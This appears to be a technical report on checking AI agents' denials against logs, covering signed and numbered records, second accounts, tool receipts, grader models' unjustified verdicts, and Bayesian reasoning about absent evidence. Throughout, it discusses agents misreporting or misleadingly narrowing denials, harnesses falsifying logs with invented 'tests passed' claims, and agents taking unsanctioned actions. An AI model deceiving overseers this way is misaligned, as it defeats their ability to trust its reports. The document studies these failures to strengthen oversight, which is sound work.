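The signed log in state E passed verification even though it lacked an email that the gateway had delivered. A digital signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters or removes an old entry breaks the chain. The log's owner could make a change and then rebuild the whole chain, but an outside party could detect this if it held a checkpoint, which is a copy of the chain's latest hash from an earlier time. No outside party held a checkpoint for the log in state E.

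Even with a checkpoint, these devices establish only integrity. Suppose an agent does nothing forbidden during a run, and its log has 50 entries with valid signatures, an intact chain and a matching checkpoint. In a second run, the agent does the same things and also uploads a file, but nothing logs the upload. The second log has the same 50 entries, signatures, hashes and checkpoint, so no check on the log can distinguish the two runs.

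Accountants have long tested separately whether recorded transactions happened (occurrence) and whether the books include every transaction (completeness). To test completeness, they start from an independent source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's log with a gateway's in both directions. If the gateway's log has an entry that the agent's lacks, the agent's log is incomplete. If the agent's log lists a delivery that the gateway's lacks, the delivery may not have happened. When buyers hear that a vendor's logs are "tamper-proof", Zhao and colleagues advise them to ask which record the agent does not write.

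Existing logging standards have a similar limit. Wu and Zhang note that some can detect missing messages in a signed stream, and others can prove that a public log is append-only. None of these standards specifies which of an agent's actions must produce a message.

### Making gaps visible

A source can help the grader notice missing entries by numbering its entries consecutively. If the grader holds entries 17 and 19 but not 18, entry 18 existed and is missing. Kekatos and colleagues prove that this test never raises a false alarm, although it doesn't show whether the entry is lost or late.

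Numbering alone doesn't reveal entries lost at the end of a stream. If a gateway wrote 19 entries and the last one never arrived, the grader holds 1 to 18 in unbroken order, with no later entry to expose the gap. A periodic report of the highest number issued so far fixes this. A grader who holds 18 entries and receives a report of 19 knows that one is missing. This matters for denials because an agent might do the denied thing just before the run ends.

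The source might also stop sending anything, including these reports. The grader then can't tell whether the source is cut off or has nothing to report. A liveness beacon is a message the source sends at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. If no beacon arrives within a set time, the grader marks the source as unavailable. Unlike detecting a gap in numbering, this requires an assumption about how long messages can take to arrive. The grader has to time the wait with its own clock, because an attacker who silences the source would also silence any signal the source sends.

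Kekatos and colleagues combine the report and the beacon in one short message giving the highest number issued, h, and the time of sending, u. A source's numbers and timestamps never decrease, so every event up to time u is numbered h or lower. Once the grader holds entries 1 to h, the record from that source is complete up to u. With several sources, the combined record is complete only up to the earliest of their times. To confirm a denial about a whole run, the grader therefore needs such a message from every source, sent after the run has ended. Kekatos and colleagues also prove that each source must send at least one message per reporting period, because a guilty run and an innocent one look the same if it sends nothing.

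All these devices work only for events that received a number. If no recorder observes a subprocess opening a connection, the event gets no number and its absence leaves no gap. The solution is to route every action through a point where a recorder outside the agent's control observes it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with five such points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. A recorder at each point numbers and chains its entries separately for each channel.

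Sardianos and colleagues say an agent cannot avoid these points without failing to act at all. That claim is too strong for the sandbox, where a tool call starts the test suite and the suite's helper program then opens its own connection. The recorder would log the tool call but not the connection, so covering the helper requires a recorder where traffic leaves the sandbox. The architecture allows for such gaps, since its guarantee covers only the channels that pass through a recorder. Before the system starts, its operator seals and publishes a list of these channels and of the known channels that bypass the recorders. An investigator can later use the list to distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

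| Device | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken numbering | A lost entry followed by a later one | Loss of the last entries |
| Report of the highest number | Loss of the last entries | A source that sends no more reports |
| Liveness beacon | A source that has gone silent | A single lost entry from a working source |
| Point every action must pass | An action missing from the agent's own log | An action that takes another route |

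### Fault experiments with a robot swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested these devices on the robot swarm described earlier, where their full design gave no silent false all-clears. They then removed one detector at a time and found that neither could replace the other. Without the check for gaps in numbering, the monitor gave one silent false all-clear when the experimenters dropped a report and none when they jammed a robot. Without the clock that detects silence, it gave none for the dropped report and two for the jammed robot.

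They also measured the effect of the short summary message, which combines the highest number and the beacon. Sending every event report together with the summaries took 364 bytes per robot per reporting period. The monitor then gave no silent false all-clear at any of the 69 moments they scored, though it returned "unknown" at 26 of them. Leaving out the summaries saved 24 bytes, less than 7%, and led to silent false all-clears at 25 of 72 moments. The dropped report was the last one its robot sent, so only the highest number could have exposed the loss. When the robots sent only summaries, the monitor gave no false all-clears but returned "unknown" at all 69 moments, because summaries can show that evidence is missing but can't replace it.

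Which component assigns the numbers also matters. In six further runs, the researchers destroyed a coordinator, a machine that collects reports from several robots and passes them on, along with the reports it hadn't yet forwarded. When the coordinator had numbered the reports, the loss stayed hidden for the remaining 22 time steps, because the replacement coordinator started a new sequence with no visible gap. When each robot numbered its own reports, the loss stayed hidden for 7 steps, until the affected robot next made contact. The monitor still gave some false all-clears unless it limited each verdict to the period for which every source had confirmed its record. By analogy, the component closest to an agent's actions, not the program that later gathers the logs, should number the log entries.

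A source may also stop sending entries because it has legitimately left. When a robot in charge of one area stopped reporting, a monitor that assumed it had departed gave 24 silent false all-clears over six missions, and a monitor that assumed it was still present left 27 moments undecided even though the robot's departure had settled them. Once the record included arrivals and departures as numbered entries, the monitor decided all 24 departure cases correctly. A grader has the same problem when a helper agent stops sending entries partway through a run, unless the record shows that the helper finished.

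The researchers simulated the network in several of these experiments and assumed honest robots in all of them. The results therefore show that the devices catch delivery losses, but they don't show that the devices would catch a source that leaves an event unnumbered.

### What an empty search confirms

The devices above concern whether the record is complete, but the search may also be incomplete when an agent says "I searched and found nothing" or a grader looks for a forbidden entry in a long log. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how business agents should behave, separates outcomes that a careless program would treat as the same. An empty match means the lookup worked and found nothing, a lookup error means it failed, and a stale result means the data are out of date. An agent that reports "no outage" because it couldn't reach the monitoring system has treated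 an error as a negative finding. Even an empty match counts as a negative finding only if the source covers the question.

An empty result confirms only that a particular query, run on a particular source at a particular time, returned nothing. Suppose an agent searches an archive for "postmortem" and gets no results. The archive may still hold a postmortem titled "incident review", the search index may not yet include it, or the agent's account may lack permission to see it. A grader has to rule out all of these before concluding that the archive holds no postmortem.

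Wu and Zhang distinguish three claims that "the record is absent" might express, each requiring different evidence. The first is that the record is missing from the search results, though another search might still find it. The second is that it is missing from everything the auditor can access, which requires knowing that the search covered every relevant source and the whole period. The third is that it did not arrive by a deadline, which requires a history of what arrived and when, because a record could have arrived on time and been deleted since. A harness that keeps logs for only a week could create this problem.

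A search certificate lets readers check how much of a log was searched. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, a language model reviews a log page by page for evidence that an agent fulfilled a duty, such as cancelling an order after losing approval for it. A negative review counts only for the page reviewed. To certify that the log contains no fulfilment, ordinary software records which entries the pages covered, the number of pages, the number of completed reviews, and the entry that marks the deadline. The certificate is valid only if the pages cover the whole supplied log, every page has a negative review, and the deadline entry exists.

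The researchers demonstrate this on a constructed log with four entries, in which an agent approved a supplier on an unverified assumption and nobody corrected it. With a valid certificate, the verdict is "violation". When they change only the number of completed reviews, from one to zero, the certificate becomes void and the verdict changes to "undetermined". The software can check that the model reviewed every page, but not that it interpreted them correctly.

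A certificate for one log doesn't show which other places a search should have covered. Flynt's test identifies those places automatically. It scans an event log for triggers, such as an escalated incident, that lack the expected response, such as a postmortem. For each one, it lists the systems an agent must search before denying that the response exists. An agent doesn't earn credit for a justified denial by getting a single empty result from one of these systems.

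### Narrowing the sandbox denial

When a denial is too broad for the records to confirm, they can often confirm a narrower one that covers only the part of S within T.

Suppose the sandbox's tool gateway numbers its entries and reports the highest number after the run ends. If the grader has every entry up to that number, the gateway's record of the run is complete. The grader still can't verify "I sent no data outside the sandbox" because of the shell scripts and the subprocess, but can confirm "no request through the tool gateway during this run contained the customer file" if no entry shows such a request.

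The narrower sentence restricts the denial to one route and one run. It also replaces "data" with something the log shows directly. The gateway records the content of each request, so the grader can look for the customer file. But a request could carry information from the file in a disguised form, which that search might miss. If the gateway's last report came 50 minutes into an hour-long run, the sentence would have to be limited to the first 50 minutes. Similarly, Wu and Zhang show that a complete record of one attempt at an action doesn't establish that the records of all attempts are complete.

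An agent can narrow a denial too far. The harness logs the text of every command, so a grader could confirm "no command I typed contained an outside address". But that is weak evidence that no data left, because a script can contain the address instead. An agent could also mislead a reader with a true statement about the gateway if it knew that the subprocess had uploaded the file. And an agent that words its denial after reading the logs can limit it to whichever part looks clean. Listing the recorded channels before the run makes this harder, because the grader can check which of them the denial leaves out.

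An agent's report should therefore also state what nobody could check. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes evidence records for changes to public registries. Each record lists the claims it supports and the claims it does not. An agent could likewise write that no request through the gateway contained the customer file, and that it does not know what the test suite's subprocesses sent. If the person who assigned the task needs assurance about the subprocesses too, they can see from the second statement that they need a recorder at the sandbox's network exit.

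## What agent logs leave out and how graders read the gaps

A grader can confirm a denial only from a record that is complete for the kind of event denied, and a record written by the agent's own side cannot by itself prove that it is complete. Few agents leave a more trustworthy record. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it, and the other thirteen keep nothing of the kind.

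A language model carried out this audit and had to cite a file and line number for every verdict. A model from another company repeated it, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and also found none that qualified. People re-checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit could only include frameworks with public source code, so products such as Claude Code are missing.

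### Gaps in ordinary logs

To find out what such logs omit, Dai and colleagues ran five of the frameworks on fourteen programming tasks in a sandbox that kept its own record of each run. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs. Each framework attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes. There were 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the frameworks.

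The sandbox's record exposed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model to send a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected calls that included a setting it didn't accept, and left those exchanges out too. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the 28 runs were missing at least one. Nobody had tampered with these records, and nothing in them looked wrong.

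SWE-agent refused at least 35 of the 37 calls, so those actions never took place, and the refused attempts left no log entries. The missing entries could mislead a grader if the denial covers attempts, as in "I never tried to delete anything," but not if it covers only completed actions, as in "I did not delete anything."

Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. So a grader can't apply one general rate of missing entries to every agent. Someone has to test each harness, and this fault was found only because there was a second account to compare with the log.

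Dai and colleagues also tested a hash chain, the easiest protection for a harness to add to its own log. They added one to the coding tool aider, then made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, which said that all the tests had passed. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them.

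### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader could still sense that something was missing, using 115 records from the Claude runs. They copied each record and either removed one entry, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until a Claude model that saw the original and the copy side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three models and a panel of volunteers then judged the records one at a time, without knowing which had been altered. Three volunteers judged each record, and the majority decided.

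| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Copies with an entry removed, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but it also flagged 42% of the clean originals. Among the records with the smallest changes, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the originals, so it was flagging most of these records whether or not they had been altered. Claude was the most useful reader, but it still missed half of the alterations.

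The last column matters most for denials, because a false denial looks true when the incriminating entry is missing. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the copies with an entry removed and 20% of the originals, so it could barely tell them apart. All four readers did better with invented entries, flagging between 46% and 93% of them. A reader can check an invented entry against the rest of the log, but a removed entry may leave nothing to check.

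The researchers also showed Claude and DeepSeek aider's 28 false logs and 14 honest ones from the same tasks, and asked whether each was a faithful account of the run. Claude labeled 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones for which it gave a usable answer. DeepSeek labeled 8 of those 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. With so few logs, the experiment could have missed a slight ability to detect omissions, but neither model came close to providing a usable test.

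Claude flagged the invented sentence about passing tests in all 14 logs that contained it, because the logs showed no output from any such test run. But when the researchers had earlier asked only what happened in these runs, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times without objecting. A grader who wants a model to question a log therefore has to ask it to explicitly.

The models made these errors because they overrated the support for their answers, not because of poor comprehension. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of the runs, respectively. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and state whether each was corroborated, meaning that it had support beyond the agent's own words. A program then located every quotation and identified who had written it. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations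 as corroborated, but the program found that only 69% were. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

The standard was also lenient, since it counted any tool output the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. Before doing the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Claude on them, and they found a gap of 30 points. People who checked a sample of 100 quotations agreed with the program on 82. When they disagreed with it about who had written a passage, they usually thought its judgment was too lenient.

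A grader with this habit could find "no other files were changed" in one of the agent's messages and report that the log corroborates the agent's final denial, even though both statements came from the agent. A program can catch this error by looking up who wrote each passage, as it did here, so the fix doesn't require a better reader. The program can also catch quotations that appear nowhere in the material, which made up 4% to 15% of the models' citations.

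### Comparing the log with a second account

The sandbox in these experiments kept its own record of each run, independently of the agent and its harness. It recorded events at two points that no harness can avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and a monitor logged every process start and file change. A program then compared this record with the harness's log in both directions, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for gateway logs, to find entries that the harness had omitted, invented or rewritten.

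For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues finalized the comparison rules before the first run. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of the 30 omissions. It flagged nothing in the 84 unaltered logs as invented or rewritten. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but these were calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs, including these 84, with the second account of a different task, the program reported mismatches in all 199.

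In an earlier round, when the program had only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it falsely flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, and so never passes through the proxy. After the researchers added exceptions for this and a few similar cases, the program flagged 1. A second writer for a new log format will probably need similar correction before its alarms can be trusted.

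Even when the exceptions are right, the proxy doesn't capture everything. One of the two alterations the program missed changed "failed" to "passed" in the output of a run's last tool call. For such outputs, the second writer has only the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. The comparison also skips the prompts the harness writes, because there is no independent record to check them against.

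A harness could also give the model false results, and the proxy would then record the same false results as the log. The researchers built a harness that reported failed tests as passed to both the model and the log. The exit codes revealed the false reports in all 11 runs where this happened. An operator could still rewrite the second account, so the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched.

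A match between the two accounts shows that the harness's log is faithful, but whether it also supports a denial depends on what the second writer records. For example, a list of every changed file could support "I changed no other file" but not "I never read the customer file", because reading a file doesn't change it.

For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers also blocked every network route out of the sandbox except the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. A setup like this would close the gap that the subprocess left in the earlier sandbox example.

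Giving the model readers the second account along with the log made little difference. On the Claude runs, the share of faults they named changed by two points or less, and most of what they cited from the new material was again the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask them to compare the two accounts for alterations, so a model might do that better than these results suggest. But a program already does it, and the whole system takes only about 230 lines of code, apart from the rules for each log format.

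### Definite verdicts from records that don't support them

A grader that is told exactly what its records cover must still return "unverifiable" when they don't settle the question. Han tested whether language models do this, using the three verdicts and the rule about removed records described earlier. The test began with 384 cases in which the records settled whether a group of agents had broken one of its own rules. Each case came in four versions: one with all the records, one without some irrelevant records, and two without decisive ones. The right verdict was therefore "unknown" for 768 of the 1,536 versions.

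The first prompt described the possible violations but did not explain when evidence is sufficient. With all the records present, the model identified all 192 violations and accused nobody in the 192 cases without one. When decisive records were missing, it gave a definite verdict on 576 of the 768 packages, or 75%. In 138 of 1,152 comparisons between a fuller and a reduced package, it switched from "violation" to "no violation" or the reverse, which the loss of records can never justify. It also changed its verdict in 125 of 384 cases where only irrelevant records were missing.

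A developer who tested this grader only on complete records would have seen no errors at all.

Han then tried a prompt that stated the rules for all three verdicts, and another that added five worked examples. Among packages where the correct answer was "unknown" and the model's output was usable, the model gave a definite verdict on 53 of 533 with the rules alone and 8 of 435 with the examples added. It never switched between opposite verdicts under either prompt.

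However, the model had much less room to write under these two prompts, and it returned usable outputs for only 78% and 67% of all packages. Neither prompt met the minimum standard that Han had registered before the experiment for treating the results as interpretable, so Han reports the outcome as inconclusive.

Even if every missing output among the 768 packages had been an unjustified definite verdict, the error rates would have been 37.5% with the rules and 44% with the examples, compared with 75% for the first prompt. Stating the rules therefore helped on this benchmark, although the true size of the improvement is unknown and all the graders used models from a single family.

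The improvement only partly carried over to records from Co-STORM, a workflow that other developers had built, where the rule concerned which citations the system may accept. When decisive records were missing, the model still answered "unknown" in every usable case, 28 of 28 with the rules and 22 of 22 with the examples. But when only irrelevant records were missing, it kept its verdict in 13 of 28 cases with the rules and 8 of 21 with the examples. On the original benchmark, it had kept its verdict in all 287 usable cases with the rules.

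The model's answers were still cautious, but they no longer distinguished missing records that mattered from those that didn't. A grader with this problem might fail to confirm an agent's true denial, despite sufficient evidence, because of an unrelated gap in the log. Twenty-eight cases from one workflow can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Published logs offer little material for studying this further. Han examined 156 traces from TraceElephant, a public collection of runs by groups of agents, and none contained the records needed to establish that any of the four kinds of rule had been broken. In 147 of them, none of the questions could be settled, and the other 9 were enough to rule out only one narrow kind of failure. This doesn't show that the agents behaved well, because the traces rarely include what each agent received or how the system updated its shared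 data. With such internal records, the model under the first prompt recognised 63% of 288 deliberate violations, compared with 26% from the agents' public outputs alone.

Offering a third verdict is evidently not enough to make a model use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the same pattern where evidence conflicts. In one condition, models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and they could still choose a side after listing evidence for both.

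### Which way graders guess

When the logs lack the decisive evidence, a grader that doesn't abstain has to guess. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that the judge then falls back on what it already believes. As a result, it will accept false denials if it assumes innocence and reject true ones if it assumes guilt.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how hiding part of a run affects graders' verdicts. They showed seven models finished runs from four collections, each with a known correct verdict, first in full and then with some of the detail hidden. When they replaced several tool operations with a single step, 31.0% of the verdicts that had been correct on the full run were no longer correct. The figure was 30.9% when they presented part of the work as done by a different component and showed only the result, and 20.3% when they replaced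 the earlier history with a marker.

A lost verdict was either a wrong answer or no usable answer. Abstaining is correct if what remains visible doesn't settle the question. The proportion of each depended heavily on how the graders worked. The table's two middle columns give the results for merged tool operations, as a share of the verdicts that had been correct. The last column covers all three ways of hiding detail, in the two collections where a verdict amounts to accepting or rejecting a run. It gives the share of bad runs that graders had correctly rejected and then passed once the detail was hidden.

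| How the grader worked | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Bad runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict at once | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| First assessed whether the evidence sufficed | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Could ask for the hidden detail | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Assessed the evidence, then audited its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each method started from the runs it had judged correctly from the full logs. But the errors clearly leaned toward passing runs. Graders that gave a verdict at once passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had at first rejected, and rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had at first accepted. They mostly treated hidden conduct as if nothing bad had happened in it, even though Sheshanarayana and Goli had instructed them not to infer that a segment was good or bad merely because it was omitted.

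Markers in the text also showed these graders where detail was hidden. A grader of real logs may not have that advantage. SWE-agent's logs, for example, have no marker where a refused call is missing, so a grader would not know to be cautious.

Graders can also err towards finding fault. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model graded a customer-support agent after seeing only the customer's request and the agent's final answer. The model was told that being unable to see the steps is not evidence of a failure, but its false-alarm rate was still 33%. Telling graders to be neutral about missing evidence did not produce neutral verdicts in either study, and the direction of the error seems to depend on the task. Developers therefore have to measure the error for each grader and kind of task rather than apply a fixed correction.

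Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. A smaller experiment with two models separated the effect of more evidence from the effect of asking again. Asking again with the same partial evidence recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, so some of the loss came from inconsistent judgment. Adding the names and order of the hidden actions, without their inputs and outputs, raised recovery to between 34% and 54%. Full detail raised it to between 74% and 83%, so a log that only lists which tools ran is a poor substitute for a full one.

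Reviewing the same evidence again did more harm than good. When graders audited their first verdicts with detail still hidden, they corrected 8.7% of those that were wrong or missing but lost 28.5% of those that had been correct. Graders that could request the hidden detail did so in only 37% of runs. If a missing record exists, ordinary software should fetch it before grading starts, because a model may not request it even when it needs it.

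### Receipts for "nothing found"

Some negative claims need no judgement from the grader. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools issues a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts. The software signs each receipt with a key the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. If the agent reports that it found no emails from Alice, a program looks up the receipt for the search and checks that the number of results is zero.

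Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a deliberate error. In 200 of these, the simulated tool had returned results but the response stated there were none. The system caught 91.3% of these false claims. A trained classifier that used only features of the response caught 60%, and querying the model twice and comparing its answers caught 35%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the 600 responses without an error.

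This is a test of refutation under favourable conditions. In all 200 cases, a receipt contradicting the agent already existed, and the program only had to find it. Basu describes this lookup as deterministic but doesn't explain why it missed almost 9% of the cases. The errors were also artificial, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a search with no results justifies a broader denial. In Flynt's example, the agent searched only Jira and concluded that no postmortem existed. It would have had a valid receipt showing zero results, so its conclusion would pass Basu's rule for claims of absence. The system also has no receipts for what a program does after a tool call starts it, so it would not help with the subprocess in the sandbox.

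The signature protects against the model but not against the software that issues the receipts. If that software has a fault like SWE-agent's, it may fail to issue a receipt. The published format also has a smaller gap, because the signature covers the hash of the output but not the number of results, which the check relies on. An auditor who has kept the output can still verify it against the hash and recount the results.

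### Dividing the work between a program and a model

The studies support giving a language model only part of this grading. The models were good at interpreting the evidence they were given. They could identify a fault from a long log, and with complete records they could recognise every violation in Han's test. They were poor at judging whether the evidence was complete, who had written it, and whether it settled the question. Ordinary programs did well at several of these tasks, provided someone had arranged for a second account of events or a signed receipt.

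The evidence is indirect because only Basu tested an agent's negative statements, and those were artificial. The other studies asked models whether a log was faithful, whether a group of agents had broken a rule, or whether a run was acceptable. The graders' 41.3% pass rate for bad runs therefore suggests that models may err toward confirming false denials, but it doesn't estimate how often they would.

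For the sandbox denial, "I sent no data outside the sandbox", a program could run checks before the model sees anything. It would list the routes by which data could leave, check which of them have a complete record for the whole run, and compare the harness's log with any second account. If any route lacked a complete record, the program would remove "confirmed" from the verdicts available to the model, because a model that is allowed to choose "confirmed" will sometimes do so without the evidence, even when instructed to abstain.

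The model then interprets the entries, for example to determine whether a particular command uploaded the customer file. To return "refuted", it must quote the entry that shows the upload, and the program checks that the entry exists and that the agent didn't write it. The agent's own messages could still count as an admission, but never as support for its denial.

The program's list of routes can be wrong, and a model may help by suggesting routes that the designers missed. Until somebody checks a suggestion, it can only make the grading more cautious. The developer should also repeat Han's tests on logs from the harness that the finished grader will be used on, because good results on one system's logs did not fully carry over to another's.

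## How far a silent log should lower belief

Two unverifiable denials can deserve very different amounts of trust. "I sent no data outside the sandbox" is unverifiable whether nobody recorded any traffic or a recorder at the exit missed only one second of the hour. A grader can express this difference in trust with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

### What silence does to the odds

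Let p be the probability that the agent did what it denies, judged before anyone opens the log. It should reflect everything else the grader knows, including how often similar agents do such things on similar tasks and the fact that this agent has denied it. Coverage, c, is the probability that, if the agent did it, the action left a record that the grader reads and understands. An incriminating entry that the grader overlooks doesn't count, because it has the same effect as a missing one.

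Suppose the grader reads the log and finds no trace of the action.

1. The agent may have acted without leaving a trace. The probability of this is p(1 − c).
2. The agent may not have acted. The probability of this is 1 − p, and an authentic log is then certain to be silent.
3. There is no other way to get a silent log, so the probability that the agent acted is

P(acted | silence) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

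The table gives the result for an agent that the grader barely suspected beforehand and for one that the grader strongly suspected.

| Coverage | Result if p = 0.2 | Result if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.818 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the probability that the agent acted divided by the probability that it did not. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. A silent log multiplies the odds by 1 − c, where c is the coverage, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8 at a coverage of 0.5, 1 to 40 at 0.9 and 1 to 400 at 0.99.

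A silent log should lower the odds that the agent took the action in proportion to the log's coverage, but the probability does not fall in the same proportion. If the grader starts at a probability of 0.9, silence from a log with half coverage lowers it only to 0.818, not to 0.45. Even a small increase in coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the odds by a further factor of ten, as much as the increase from 0 to 0.9.

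Step 2 assumes that innocent runs never leave a guilty-looking entry. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the general formula, which drops this assumption. If innocent runs produce such an entry with probability f, silence multiplies the odds of guilt by (1 − c)/(1 − f). With coverage c at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the factor is 0.105 instead of 0.1, which hardly matters. If f equals c, the factor is 1 and silence carries no information.

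Choosing p is harder because a count of past cases includes only those that somebody detected. A grader might start from the 10 runs out of 122 in which UK AISI's agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, which gives about 0.08. If the records behind that count captured only half of such actions, the true figure would be nearer 0.16. Low coverage can therefore mislead a grader both by making a silent log less informative and by making the estimate of p too low.

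### The dispute over absent evidence

The formula contradicts the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan to an 1895 paper by the geologist Thomas Sheppard, who credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. The dispute was about whether a glacier had carried certain foreign rocks to England. A critic of that theory asked where the glacier's terminal moraine was, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Sheppard answered that the lack of a moraine would not mean there had been no ice.

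Two years later, Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land, because it would have left traces in innumerable places and they were missing. Brewer points out that Bell was breaking the rule he is supposed to have coined. But the two arguments are compatible if a glacier could easily leave no lasting moraine and a sea would almost certainly leave a mark somewhere. In the terms used here, coverage was low for the glacier and high for the sea.

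Applied to the sandbox, the disputed argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the agent had sent data out, the log would probably show it.
2. The grader searched the log and found nothing.
3. Therefore, the agent probably sent no data out.

Logic textbooks traditionally class this as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) defends it as reasonable in many practical situations. *Jumping to a Conclusion*, by Walton and Gordon, calls premise 1 the depth-of-search premise and gives the example of a man suspected of being a spy. If a competent security service has investigated him thoroughly and found nothing, it is reasonable to conclude that he probably isn't one. The conclusion is defeasible, meaning that new evidence could overturn it. Kim Philby, for example, hid his spying for the Soviet Union for most of his career in British intelligence.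 Walton and Gordon hold that the argument becomes a fallacy when someone draws the conclusion without searching deeply enough.

Premise 1 can be very weak and silence will still count as some evidence that the agent did not act. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that three conditions are enough. The grader must not already be certain that the agent acted, an entry must be more probable if the agent acted than if it did not, and the grader must take all relevant background knowledge into account. Elliott Sober reached the same result from the law of likelihood, which holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Under either hypothesis, the probabilities of an entry and of silence add up to 1, so if acting makes an entry more likely, it makes silence less likely, and silence favours innocence.

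Sober concluded that the slogan is false taken literally. He thought people accept it because the absence of evidence is often such weak evidence that ignoring it does no harm. For example, if p is 0.2 and coverage is 0.01, a silent log lowers the probability only to 0.198.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the mathematics but objects that it settles only the direction of the change in belief. Sober's main example was the search for a fossil intermediate between two species. If an expedition finds none, how much that matters depends on how likely it was to miss one, which depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how they might have fossilised and where the expedition dug. Scientists can reasonably disagree about each of these. Strevens argues that without an agreed probability of missing a fossil, they cannot tell whether the intermediate probably never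 existed or they have hardly begun to look. If they do find a fossil, they can agree on what it shows even if they disagree about the chances of finding one, because no fossil could exist without the animal.

Logs have the same asymmetry. An authentic entry refutes a denial whatever the log's coverage, but how far a missing entry should lower belief that the event happened depends entirely on 1 − c. If the grader merely guesses c, Strevens's objection applies in full, and the resulting probability is a personal opinion, however precise it looks. Unlike a palaeontologist, however, a developer can repeat the event on purpose and count how often the log misses it.

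Premise 2 is less disputed but easy to get wrong in practice. Stephens notes that someone who never looks for bear tracks will see none whether or not a bear came by, so seeing none isn't evidence either way. Strevens likewise sets aside the case in which the expedition's truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. A grading program makes this mistake if it treats a log file it failed to open as an empty log.

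Brewer raises the opposite objection, using the example of blueschist, a rock that some geologists think forms only when one tectonic plate slides beneath another. No one has found blueschist older than about a billion years. Some infer that plate tectonics was not operating before then, while others reply that erosion or a hotter Earth may have destroyed the older rock. Finding blueschist that old was never very likely, so on Sober's account its absence should count for little. Brewer argues that geologists should treat the absence as evidence anyway, because doing so leads them to investigate what would have survived. That justifies investigating but not changing a probability, so a grader can follow the advice by looking for a missing network capture without changing p.

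### Form, content and the burden of proof

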